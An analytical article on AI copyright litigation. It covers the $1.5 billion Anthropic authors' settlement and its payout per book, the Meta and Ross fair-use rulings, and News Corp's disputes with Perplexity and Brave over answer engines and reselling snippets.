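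The authors also had reasons to settle. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes their case on the downloads as strong but not certain to succeed. Even if they had won, the damages award might not have stood, because courts have questioned whether statutory damages for a very large class can become so high that they violate the defendant's right to due process.

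Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated copies. In return, the class gave up its claims over how Anthropic had acquired and copied the books on the settlement's list before 25 August 2025. Class members can still sue over anything Claude writes and over anything Anthropic does after that date. Owners of books not on the list gave up no claims.

Thomson told investors that Anthropic was paying "for using pirated books". That is fair as shorthand, but "using" could suggest that the money was for training. Alsup had already ruled that training was lawful, so the authors could have won damages at trial only for downloading and keeping the books. Anthropic also states in the settlement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training data of any model it released commercially, though this does not cover unreleased models.

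Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and then retired. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, delayed final approval in May 2026 to get answers to objections that the lawyers were getting too much and class members a "pittance", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026). She overruled the objections and approved the settlement on 20 July, but awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, down from the $300 million they first requested and the $187.5 million they requested later. The reduction from the second request is worth about $190 to the owners of each claimed book.

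### What a book is worth

The usual figure of $3,000 per book is rounded. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the lawyers for the authors and publishers filed in September, gives enough detail to calculate it more exactly.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Divided by 482,460 listed works | $3,109 per work |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Expenses, awards to the named authors and a reserve for costs | −$20,900,197 |
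| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided by 449,731 claimed works | $3,063 per work |
| Half of that | $1,532 |

The fees barely reduce the payment per book, because about 7% of the listed works went unclaimed and the money for those goes to the claimed works. Interest also adds a little to the payments.

The last row assumes that author and publisher share the money equally. Bloomberg Government's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) explains that this is the default for trade and university-press books. The two can instead divide the money according to their contract, and educational books have their own rules.

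Anthropic is paying $3,109 per work before costs, which is about four times the statutory minimum, a tenth of the ordinary maximum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Authors who objected that the sum was too low were comparing it with the maximums. In his preliminary approval, Alsup instead compared it with $750, which he called the most common award in copyright cases. Anthropic is paying far more than it would have cost to buy the books.

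HarperCollins's share of the settlement depends on how many of its titles are on the list, which News Corp has not announced. With an equal split, every 1,000 titles would bring the publisher about $1.5 million. Bloomsbury, the British publisher of Harry Potter, told its shareholders in *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved* that it had 14,087 titles on the list, which should be worth about $21.6 million to it. HarperCollins is much bigger, so its share may well be tens of millions of dollars.

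The money would be useful but not transformative. HarperCollins would need about 18,700 titles on the list for its share to equal a tenth of the $287 million that News Corp's book division earned in fiscal 2026. The payment will also be a one-off, and will arrive too late to count towards that year's record results.

### Who has been paid so far

Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion into the fund by 19 August 2026. The only timely appeals came from law firms disputing the fees, so they did not delay the settlement itself. Class Counsel put the first instalment at $2,203.56 per claimed work, about 70% of the total. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the week of 23 November as the expected payment date, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that money was reaching authors that week.

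Multiplying the number of titles by the payment per title can overestimate what a publisher receives. Bloomsbury's first payment was £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026), but half of the first instalment on all 14,087 titles would have been $15.5 million. Some of the difference is probably a delay, since the administrator holds back payment for any book whose owners disagree about the split. Some may be permanent, if authors are entitled to more than half or if some titles went unclaimed. HarperCollins could face a similar shortfall.

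Anthropic still owes $450 million plus interest, due by 25 September 2027 or 30 days after a qualifying funding event, whichever comes first. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) treats the company's November IPO as such an event, which would make the money due in December 2026.

### Kadrey v. Meta and the flood of AI books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal district decided a very similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, and disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors, among them Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he stressed that it had won because these authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence, and that training on copyrighted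 books without permission would be illegal in many cases.

The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but in tests it produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta's copying cost them licence fees for training, but Chhabria refused to count those lost fees as market harm.

He thought they should have focused on a different injury, now usually called market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce an enormous number of new novels very cheaply. None of them has to copy a sentence from anyone, but together they may take readers away from human writers. Suppose a romance novelist sells 1,000 copies a month, and AI-written romances grow to a fifth of all romance sales. If total sales stay the same and every human writer loses the same share of sales, the novelist would then sell 800.

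Alsup had rejected a version of this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well could lead to competing books. Copyright, in his view, doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria answered that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time. The two judges disagree about whether market harm must come from copies of a work or can also come from new works that the copying made possible. Chhabria's reading seems to fit the statute better, since it concerns the effect of the *use* on the market, but it also extends harm well beyond lost sales replaced by pirated copies.

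Market dilution is the legal argument closest to Thomson's complaint about slop, and it would be hard to prove. An author would have to show lost sales and that training on copyrighted books caused them. The number of AI books alone would not prove lost sales, since few people may read them, just as few people listen to the AI music on Deezer. Causation would also be hard to show, because a model trained only on old books and licensed text might have produced just as many competing books.

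Newspapers would have a further difficulty, because a model without access to search cannot flood the market for breaking news. It could still compete with recipes, travel guides, explainers and other articles that do not date quickly.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US ruling on AI training and fair use went against the AI company. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to a competitor, so Ross trained its system on questions and answers that a contractor had based on the headnotes.

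Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes how Judge Stephanos Bibas changed his mind about the case. In 2023 he had left most of it for a jury, but in February 2025 he ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use. Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw, and Bibas found harm to Westlaw's market and to a potential market for AI training data.

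Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The law firm Baker Botts calls it the first federal appeal on whether AI training is fair use. The judges heard argument on 11 June 2026 but have not yet issued an opinion, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page tracking the appeal.

The judges have to decide whether Westlaw's headnotes, which are short paraphrases of court decisions, are original enough for copyright to protect, and whether Ross's use of them was fair. If the headnotes are not protected, Ross wins without any ruling on AI. The judges seem less likely to decide the case that way. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw.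 Ross's lawyer conceded that the two products are "at some level" the same to a user, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler.

A win for Thomson Reuters would not necessarily be a defeat for chatbot makers. In *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Jahner (2026) points out that Ross's system did not generate text, that legal summaries involve little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than Claude or Llama competes with a novel. On that last point, News Corp's disputes look more like Ross's than the novelists', because a service that answers questions about the news may well substitute for a newspaper.

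### From training to fetching the news

None of these decisions binds the federal court in New York where News Corp's subsidiaries are suing Perplexity. Alsup's ruling still stands after the settlement, but other courts do not have to follow it, as Silicon Canals notes. A Third Circuit ruling would carry more weight in New York but would not bind courts there either. The settlement sets no legal precedent, but Luke McDonagh, a law professor at the London School of Economics, told Fortune (2025) that it might set a business precedent. Thomson also uses it as a business precedent when he promises investors "sequels".

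Even if the Supreme Court ruled that all training is fair use, much of a case about retrieval would remain open, because the copying is different. If a search service copies a Wall Street Journal scoop and shows a user a summary ten minutes after publication, the user may have no reason to open the Journal. Alsup had no evidence of this kind of substitution. Anthropic used the books for training, the public saw none of their text, and nobody claimed that a conversation with Claude had replaced a particular novel.

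Some of the differences favour the AI companies, such as the weaker protection for factual writing. Showing people copied text also does not automatically rule out fair use. In April 2026 the Third Circuit held that UpCodes, an online database of building codes, was probably entitled to republish a standards body's copyrighted text word for word. Unlike the Journal's articles, those standards had been made part of the law, but the standards body had also failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its customers. To prove that AI companies are taking its own customers, News Corp would need better evidence than the fall in The Sun's audience.

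Alsup and Chhabria also differed on whether to judge the taking of the books separately from their later use. Alsup did so in Anthropic's case, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and judged the two together. Alsup's approach would benefit News Corp, which accuses Brave of disguising its crawlers, because a court could then find the taking unlawful even if the later use was fair. But LibGen's copies were already pirated when Anthropic downloaded them, whereas a crawler on a newspaper's site collects pages that the publisher itself put online, some for anyone to read and some only for subscribers. Neither judge had to decide whether collecting such pages counts as piracy.

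## The lawsuit against Perplexity over AI answers

News Corp is testing in court whether an AI company may collect news pages without permission and write answers from them. On 21 October 2024 two of its subsidiaries, Dow Jones (publisher of The Wall Street Journal) and NYP Holdings (publisher of the New York Post), sued Perplexity in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Perplexity, a San Francisco company, launched its "answer engine" in 2022. It answers users' questions with a short text and links to web pages. The publishers argue that someone who has read the answer has little reason to open the newspaper.

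The rulings on training matter less in this case than they did for Anthropic. Perplexity (2025) told the judge in a letter that it does not build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It finds relevant text on the web and passes it to other companies' models, which use it to write an answer.

### From article to answer

Suppose the Journal publishes a scoop at nine in the morning and a Perplexity user asks about it at ten. The table shows how the article would move through Perplexity's system, as the publishers describe it in Dow Jones' *Complaint* (2024).

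| Step | What happens to the article | What the publishers allege |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | A crawler requests the page and saves the text | Unlicensed copying, at input |
| Index | Perplexity stores the text in a searchable database | Unlicensed copying, at input |
| Retrieve | The software picks the article and copies text from it into the model's "context window", alongside the user's question | Further copying, which they count under output |
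| Write | The model composes an answer | Infringement at output, if the answer reproduces or closely summarises the article |
| Cite | The answer shows a link to the source | No copying, but the link makes readers trust the answer and skip the article |

The claim about inputs is the broader of the two. If the court accepts it, Perplexity infringes copyright as soon as it stores an article, even if no user ever asks about it. The publishers would not have to compare thousands of answers with thousands of articles. They allege that Perplexity copied hundreds of thousands of their articles, but this is partly a guess, since only Perplexity knows what its index contains. They believe the copies came from their own sites, from the sites of companies that license their articles, and perhaps from other companies' search indexes, which could include those of a seller of search data such as Brave.

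The claim about outputs depends on what Perplexity shows its users. In one example, a user of Perplexity Pro, the $20-a-month version, asked for the full text of a New York Post article from August 2024. Perplexity copied the first 139 words exactly, then added five paragraphs that had never appeared in the Post and presented them as part of the article.

The publishers want up to $150,000 for each infringement, and they count every digital copy as a separate infringement, including the copy in the context window. That looks wrong, since statutory damages under the Copyright Act are set per work, not per copy. The total also depends on whether a work is a single article or a whole issue. If 100,000 articles came from 1,000 daily issues, the minimum award would be $75 million counting by article but $750,000 counting by issue. The publishers could argue that each article counts as a work because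 they also publish it separately online.

They also want the court to order Perplexity to destroy any index that contains their articles. That could hurt Perplexity more than paying damages would, since without an index it would have much less material to draw answers from.

### Invented text under the Post's name

Copyright doesn't cover the five invented paragraphs, because Perplexity did not copy them from the Post. The publishers are suing over them under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids using a name in a way likely to confuse people about who made or approved a product. The act also protects famous names from dilution, meaning uses that make them less distinctive or damage their reputation. The publishers argue that readers will take the invented paragraphs for the Post's reporting and blame the Post for the mistakes.

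Perplexity responds to a similar claim by CNN that naming a source does not claim affiliation with it. Perplexity (2026) also invokes nominative fair use, a doctrine that lets people use a trademark to refer to its owner. This defense works well for a link that correctly credits a story to the Post, but less well for text the Post never published, because the credit is false.

The publishers still have to show that the errors are likely to confuse real users, and a few examples collected for a lawsuit can't establish how common the errors are. But the European Broadcasting Union's testers also found that Perplexity had altered a quotation.

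Perplexity could reduce such errors by keeping closer to the article's wording, but it would then copy more. It could avoid both the errors and the copied wording by paraphrasing accurately, but that raises the hardest copyright question in the case.

### Perplexity's defences

Perplexity sets out much of its thinking in its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), a brief against The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, which are suing it separately. The brief opens with the rule that nobody can own facts and illustrates it with questions such as how many bedrooms the White House has and how many Vermeer paintings exist. The defence is very strong for questions like these.

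The defence does not cover 139 words of the Post's own prose. Detailed summaries are less clear-cut, because they can use new words and still closely follow an article's structure and choice of material. In November 2025 another judge in the Manhattan court ruled that a group of publishers had alleged enough to proceed with a claim that the AI company Cohere's summaries infringed their copyright. The judge did not decide whether the summaries actually infringed it.

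Perplexity also says that the newspapers' articles are a tiny part of the information it draws on. This is probably true, but it doesn't help Perplexity much, because under the third fair use factor courts consider how much of the article Perplexity used, not how much of its index the article makes up.

Perplexity's comparison with search engines is more promising. In its answer to the News Corp complaint, Perplexity argued that courts have long treated "compiling copyrighted content to create a searchable database" as fair use, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). Its best precedent is probably *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision by the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the Manhattan court. The Second Circuit held that it was fair use for Google to scan millions of books without permission so that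 people could search them and see short snippets. The judges imagined a student who learns from a snippet what year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and so doesn't need the biography. They did not count that as a relevant loss to the author, because the student had taken only a fact.

But Google showed very little of each book. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes, a company that recorded television news and let its clients search the recordings and watch clips of up to ten minutes. An answer from Perplexity that gives a single fact resembles Google's snippets, while one that reproduces most of an article is closer to TVEyes's clips.

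Outside New York, the Third Circuit has ruled against Ross, the start-up that had used Westlaw's content, in its appeal. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

Links to sources are another part of the defence. Crediting a source avoids plagiarism but does not replace permission to copy. The links matter mainly to the question of market harm, because readers who follow them could make up for some of the visits that publishers lose to the answers.

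Perplexity also says that it does a different job from a newspaper, because it draws on many sources to answer whatever a user asks. The publishers reply that it has offered a daily news briefing without employing any reporters. They also quote its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, as saying that "Perplexity would be useless" without new web content. That supports Thomson's point that answer engines need a constant supply of fresh text, although new web content includes much more than newspapers.

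In the Times and Tribune cases, Perplexity adds that its users are responsible for any infringing answers. It relies on a 2008 Second Circuit decision about Cablevision, a cable company whose customers recorded programmes on its servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. Perplexity says the same reasoning applies to its users, and it calls the prompts behind the newspapers' examples "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026).

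That is a fair point about requests for an article's full text, which few ordinary readers are likely to make. It is less convincing when someone asks an open question and Perplexity's software chooses the article. The Times and the Tribune replied in May 2026 that Perplexity cannot blame users for what its own system writes, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Perplexity's argument also applies only to outputs. The company did not ask the judge to dismiss the claim about inputs, and it left fair use for later.

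### Offers to share revenue

News Corp's subsidiaries wrote to Perplexity in July 2024, objecting to its use of their articles and offering to discuss a licence. In their original complaint, they said that Perplexity "did not bother to respond". Within two months, in December, they amended the complaint to acknowledge that Perplexity had seemingly replied and offered information about its revenue-sharing model, as National Law Review reported. They still considered the model inadequate.

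Perplexity had announced its Publishers' Program at the end of July 2024, promising publishers an unspecified share of revenue from advertisements it planned to introduce. The publishers objected that Perplexity had taken their articles first and then tried to set the price alone.

Unlike the lump sums that some AI companies prefer, revenue sharing has the advantage of giving Perplexity a reason to keep paying for as long as it uses the articles. But publishers risk having little revenue to share. Digiday reported concerns about low adoption and vague payment terms in a later version of the scheme. Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publishing partnerships, has said that there is "no world in which Perplexity is successful but publishers are not", according to Fortune (2025). Digiday's *Perplexity's new 'trust and transparency' pitch does little to win over publishers* describes how CNN sued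 the company on 28 May 2026 while Chan was promising publishers more trust and transparency at an industry event.

These offers may show good faith, but they are not a licence that News Corp accepted. The publishers could even use them in court as evidence that Perplexity considers this kind of use worth paying for. Perplexity can reply that companies often pay for goodwill without a legal duty to.

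### The case so far

In February 2025 Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case or move it to Northern California, where the company is based. It argued that its business in New York had too little to do with the alleged infringement. Judge Katherine Polk Failla denied the motion in full on 21 August (Failla, 2025, *Opinion and Order*). She noted that Perplexity rents an office in New York, employs its chief strategy officer and other staff there, and aims advertisements at New Yorkers. She also refused to drop ten works from the case.

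A judge deciding this kind of motion takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The ruling therefore settled where the case would go ahead, but not whether Perplexity had infringed copyright or whether fair use protects it.

Most of the dispute since then has been over discovery, when the two sides must give each other evidence. The publishers asked to inspect the source code for Perplexity's crawlers and for the software that handles questions. Perplexity objected that this would be a heavy burden and that technical documents would give them enough information. Failla called a hearing for November 2025 and later approved the two sides' agreed rules for inspecting source code, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

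In March 2026 the publishers failed to get documents on how Perplexity measures and improves its product's performance (Weld, 2026, *Publishers Can't Get Performance Docs From Perplexity*). Those documents might have shown whether Perplexity counts an answer as a success when the user doesn't click on anything. In April the court ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user-activity logs (Moreno, 2026, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*).

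Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026) lists deadlines of 20 July for evidence about the facts and 19 October for expert evidence, with a pretrial conference on 15 September. By early December there was no public report of a trial date, a ruling on fair use or a settlement. News Corp did end its litigation with Brave on 4 December, on undisclosed terms, according to Katz's *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (2026).

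### The New York Times and other publishers

The New York Times sued Perplexity in the same court on 5 December 2025. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2025) argues, much as News Corp's subsidiaries did, that Perplexity copies articles as input, reproduces or closely summarises them in its answers, and attributes invented text to the newspaper. Both complaints also quote an old Perplexity slogan, "Skip the links", as evidence that the company meant its answers to replace visits to publishers' sites. News Corp's subsidiaries quoted it in their first paragraph, and the Times took it from their court filings because Perplexity seems to have stopped using it since they sued.

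The slogan is useful evidence of Perplexity's aim, but "the links" could mean either news articles or the search results that lead to them. The second reading is plausible because Perplexity competes with Google, and it fits Perplexity's other marketing, which contrasts its answers with traditional search engines' "lots of links to sift through". The result for a publisher may be the same either way, since a user who skips the search results never reaches the article. Advertising is also evidence only of what a company hoped would happen, while the fourth fair use factor is about the effect on the market.

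The Times told Perplexity's crawler to stay away in February 2024 and later blocked it outright, although its complaint dates the block to both April and November 2024. The Times says Perplexity tried to reach its site more than 175,000 times in August 2025 alone. That figure counts attempts, which may not have succeeded, but the Times also cites researchers at Cloudflare, a company that sells tools for blocking crawlers. They reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity used undeclared ones posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. If that is right, Perplexity will find it harder to argue that it read only what publishers had left open to everyone.

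The Times also tested the API that Perplexity offers to other businesses. It gave the system the titles of Times articles and told it to retrieve and write out the text, and the answers included long verbatim passages. These tests show what Perplexity's system can reproduce on request but give little evidence of what its users normally read, which is why Perplexity complains about litigation-driven prompts. A summary of the recommendations in "The Best Slippers", from the Times's product-review site Wirecutter, is closer to everyday use. Someone who already knows which slippers the review recommends and why has little reason to open it.

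Failla declined to treat the Times and Tribune suits as related to News Corp's. Judge Loretta Preska is handling both, so two judges on the same court could reach different conclusions about the same technology.

Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, counted around six cases against Perplexity by June 2026:

- Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued in September 2025. Discovery in their case runs until March 2027, and the lawyers expect a two-week jury trial, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Rochon sets Scheduling Order in Encyclopaedia Britannica v. Perplexity AI* (2025).
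- CNN alleges that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 of its works after the two failed to agree on a licence. The law firm Knobbe Martens thinks that the failed talks could doom a fair use defence. That may be too strong, since the Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that a refusal of permission does not count against fair use.
- In Japan, the newspaper companies Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun sued in August 2025.

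Reddit has also sued over the scraping of its content for Perplexity, and a judge let most of that case go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Publishers lost one case about AI answers on 30 September 2026, when a judge dismissed Penske Media's suit over Google's AI summaries, according to Bryant (2026) in *Penske Media Lawsuit Over Google's AI Search Summaries Dismissed*. That was an antitrust case, so it decides little about copyright.

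### What readers' clicks could show

News Corp's subsidiaries say they get "virtually no click-through traffic" from Perplexity's links, although Perplexity was handling about 250 million questions a month when they sued. If they are right, the links do very little to make up for any readers the publishers lose. But the low traffic doesn't show that Perplexity's answers take readers away, because some of the people asking would never have opened the Journal or the Post.

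TollBit, which sells licences and analytics to publishers and AI companies, found in early 2025 that AI bots send publishers 95.7% less traffic on average than Google search does, according to Digiday. Suppose 10,000 people search Google for a Journal scoop and 10% of them, or 1,000 people, click through to the Journal. If the same number asked Perplexity instead, 43 would click through at TollBit's rate.

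| How many would otherwise have searched on Google | Visits without Perplexity | Visits with Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1,000 | 43 | −957 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 43 | −257 |
| 430 | 43 | 43 | 0 |

If fewer than 430 would have searched, Perplexity brings the Journal more visits than it takes away. So the low click rate proves a loss only if there is also evidence of what people would have done without Perplexity.

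Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* that search traffic to 64 publishers has dropped 42% since Google launched its AI summaries in 2024. This suggests that AI answers can take many readers from publishers, but other things changed over the same period, and the figure concerns Google rather than Perplexity. Zhao and Berman (2025) point out in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that generative AI can lower demand for news but can also refer readers to it and help them discover it.

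The best evidence would come from an experiment. Perplexity could leave the Journal's articles out of its answers for a random half of its users, and a research panel that tracks browsing could record whether those users visit the Journal more often than the other half. Without an experiment, an expert could compare people who have started using Perplexity with similar people who haven't. The Journal charges for most of its articles, so subscriptions cancelled or never bought would matter more than single visits.

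Even a proven loss of readers might not be enough, because under the reasoning in the Google Books case, the loss counts only if readers stay away because they have already read the Journal's own sentences, rather than because Perplexity told them a fact. The logs that Perplexity has to hand over could help to distinguish these two causes if they record clicks. If users click through to articles at least as often after answers that quote at length as after answers that give only the facts, Perplexity can argue that the copied wording caused the publishers no loss. The publishers would reply that Perplexity could not have written either kind of answer without first copying the article into its index.

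The plaintiffs can also argue that Perplexity deprived them of licence fees, which doesn't depend on clicks. In the TVEyes case, the Second Circuit counted Fox News's lost licence fees as market harm, whereas Judge Chhabria refused to count lost fees for AI training. OpenAI already pays News Corp to use its journalism in answers, so that contract may be better evidence against Perplexity than any traffic figures.

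## The dispute with Brave over reselling news text

News Corp relied on its licences even more heavily in its dispute with Brave Software, the San Francisco browser and search company. News Corp accused Brave of copying newspaper articles and reselling the text to AI companies that might otherwise buy a licence from News Corp. Brave replied that it was doing what every search engine has to do. The two sides dropped the case in December 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court has decided whether Thomson was right to accuse Brave of theft.

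### Who sued whom

Brave sued News Corp twice before News Corp's subsidiaries made any claim of their own in court.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | News Corp sends Brave's chief executive, Brendan Eich, a cease-and-desist letter with a 14-day deadline |
| 12 March 2025 | Brave sues News Corp and four of its subsidiaries, 13 days after the letter |
| June 2025 | The two sides drop the case so that they can negotiate |
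| 19 May 2026 | Brave files a new suit |
| 21 July 2026 | Dow Jones and NYP Holdings respond with counterclaims for copyright infringement |
| 2 November 2026 | The New York Times and the publishers of three other newspapers sue Brave in New York |
| 2–3 December 2026 | Brave and News Corp drop all their claims, and the court closes the case |

In the letter, News Corp told Brave to stop using its content and demanded payment for past use. It also asked which AI firms had received its articles, on what terms Brave was selling them, and how to recognise Brave's crawlers. Instead of answering, Brave sued for a declaratory judgment that its conduct was lawful. Brave had good reason to expect a lawsuit, because News Corp had sued Perplexity four months earlier and mentioned that case in the letter. Suing first also let Brave choose a court near its headquarters.

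The dismissal in June 2025 left both sides free to sue again, under Brave Software and News Corp's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal Without Prejudice* (2025). Each side paid its own costs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Brave Software, News Corp. voluntarily dismiss case* (2025). A year later, News Corp said in its *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) that it had believed it had a deal after nearly a year of negotiating, and that Brave then "walked away".

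Press accounts make this sequence unclear. Tani (2026), in *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement*, wrote on the day of the counterclaims that News Corp "is suing" Brave. That is fair, since a counterclaim can win damages like any other claim, but News Corp was already the defendant. Stempel (2026), reporting for Reuters, called Brave's May filing a revised complaint, although it opened a new case, No. 4:26-cv-04758, in the federal court for Northern California. Bloomberg Law's *News Corp., Dow Jones Sued by Browser Seeking to Avoid IP Claims* (2026) dated the letter to "February", which a reader in May 2026 would take to mean February 2026, but the letter dates from February 2025.

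News Corp waited almost seventeen months after its letter before making a claim in court. The delay supports its statement that it would have preferred to sell Brave a licence, but fits less well with the "immediate" and irreparable injury alleged in the counterclaims.

### What Brave sells

Brave's crawler copies web pages into an index, which held 40 billion pages by February 2026, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). Brave uses the index for its free search engine. Since May 2023, Brave has also sold access to the index through an API, mainly to companies that need current information for their AI products.

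When News Corp sent its letter, Brave offered the API in tiers. "Data for Search" supplied ordinary snippets, the short extracts that appear under a search result. The dearer "Data for AI" tier added two things:

- "Extra-alternate Snippets", further passages from the same pages, which people using the ordinary search engine do not see.
- "Summarizer", which uses RAG to write a summary of the search results. Brave now calls it AI Answers.

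News Corp believes that Brave stored full copies of its articles to pick out passages for each query. It had not seen Brave's systems when it alleged this, but the claim is very plausible. Brave has said that an AI model finds the text on a page most relevant to a query, and the model can hardly do that without having the text.

Brave gave customers the right to use the data when answering questions. Premium customers also got "storage rights", which let them keep the data and train AI models on it. In July 2023 a journalist asked Josep Pujol, Brave's chief of search, how it could sell such rights. He replied that they were rights to "the output of the API request" and not to the content. Brave was therefore not claiming to own anyone's articles, but if the output contains three paragraphs from the New York Post, Brave is still delivering a copy of them, however it describes them in its terms.

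The API seems to have raised Brave's revenue, which was an estimated $26 million in 2023. Later reports put the annual rate at about $100 million. News Corp attributes the growth to the sale of publishers' content but gives no breakdown. Brave said in February 2026 that most of the ten leading language models used its API and that it was handling "billions" of calls a week.

The price usually cited in these disputes, $5 per thousand queries, can't be what most customers pay. At that rate, two billion calls a week would bring in $520 million a year, about five times Brave's reported revenue. Many of the calls must be free or heavily discounted, unless the figures come from very different dates.

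### How much text half a cent buys

News Corp alleges that, at least until March 2025, each extra snippet contained about 150 to 260 words copied exactly from an article, and that Brave supplied up to five snippets for each search result. Five snippets would total about 750 to 1,300 words from a single article, compared with about 50 words in an ordinary search result. At $5 per thousand queries, a customer whose query returned ten results with five snippets each would get about 7,500 to 13,000 words for half a cent.

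News Corp refers to prices "as low as" $5 per thousand and describes Data for AI as the more expensive product, so the longer passages may have cost more than that.

Brave Software gave a very different figure for the length in its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2025). It said that every snippet, including those for AI, was limited to 300 characters, and that a chatbot could receive up to five snippets per website. A 300-character snippet is about 50 words.

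| | Brave's figures | News Corp's figures |
|---|---|---|
| One snippet | about 50 words | 150 to 260 words |
| Five snippets from one article | about 250 words | 750 to 1,300 words |
| Share of a 1,000-word article | 25% | 75% to 100% |
| Words per dollar, with one article per query | 50,000 | 150,000 to 260,000 |

These accounts may be closer than they look, because News Corp may have mistaken all the text that the API returned from an article for a single snippet, then multiplied it by five. Five snippets at Brave's limit total about 250 words, which is roughly the top of News Corp's range for one snippet. News Corp's own examples fit this explanation. It reports about 215 words from a Post article, 140 from a Barron's article and 120 from a Wall Street Journal article, and the last two are below its minimum for one snippet.

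Other evidence suggests that the API returned more than five short snippets. News Corp says it also reproduced an entire Post article with minimal changes, which five snippets could do only if the article was very short. The New York Times later reported that in its test the API returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one story, far more than five 300-character snippets could hold, according to Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*. But the Times sued twenty months after News Corp's letter, and it may have tested a later version of the product or combined the results of several queries.

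Brave also said that a snippet is less than 1% of a page on average. A 300-character snippet, the longest Brave allows, is 1% of a page with 30,000 characters, or about 5,000 words. Few news articles are that long. The same snippet is about 5% of a 1,000-word article.

Almost all of News Corp's allegations about what customers received concern the period before March 2025. News Corp believes that Brave stopped crawling its sites and removed them from its search results at about the time of the first suit, to limit the damages. It also says that Brave never promised to make this permanent and may still have picked up the articles from other websites. Brave had apparently stopped taking articles from News Corp's own sites about seventeen months before Thomson attacked it on the August 2026 earnings call.

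### Crawlers without a name

Thomson accused Brave of using "masked" crawlers, which do not identify themselves to publishers. News Corp cites Brave's help page as an admission of this.

Brave may have had an innocent reason for not identifying its crawler. Publishers need to appear in Google's results, but they lose little by blocking a search engine with less than 1% of the market. If many sites allow Google and block every other crawler, a small competitor that identifies itself cannot build a full index.

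Brave Software said it respected other signals from publishers. It did not index pages behind a paywall or login, or pages with a "noindex" tag, an instruction to search engines to leave a page out. It also covered only sites that Google indexes. A newspaper that used a general noindex tag to stop Brave from reselling its articles would also remove them from Google, and so lose most of its search traffic.

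The masking does not decide whether Brave infringed copyright, because a copy can be lawful or unlawful whether or not the crawler gives its name. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court also doubted that bad faith has any place in fair use. Masking could matter more for damages. News Corp could present it as evidence that Brave knew publishers would object, and wilful infringement carries higher maximum damages. Brave could answer that it sincerely believed its copying was lawful, as its decision to ask a court suggests.

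### Brave's arguments

Brave's central argument is that nobody can run a search engine without copying the web. A search engine has to store and analyse pages before it can identify which ones answer a question. If that copying is infringement, Brave argued, publishers could shut down any search engine they chose. Only Google and Microsoft could afford to pay them all, it said, and AI start-ups without their own search engine would have to buy results from their largest competitors.

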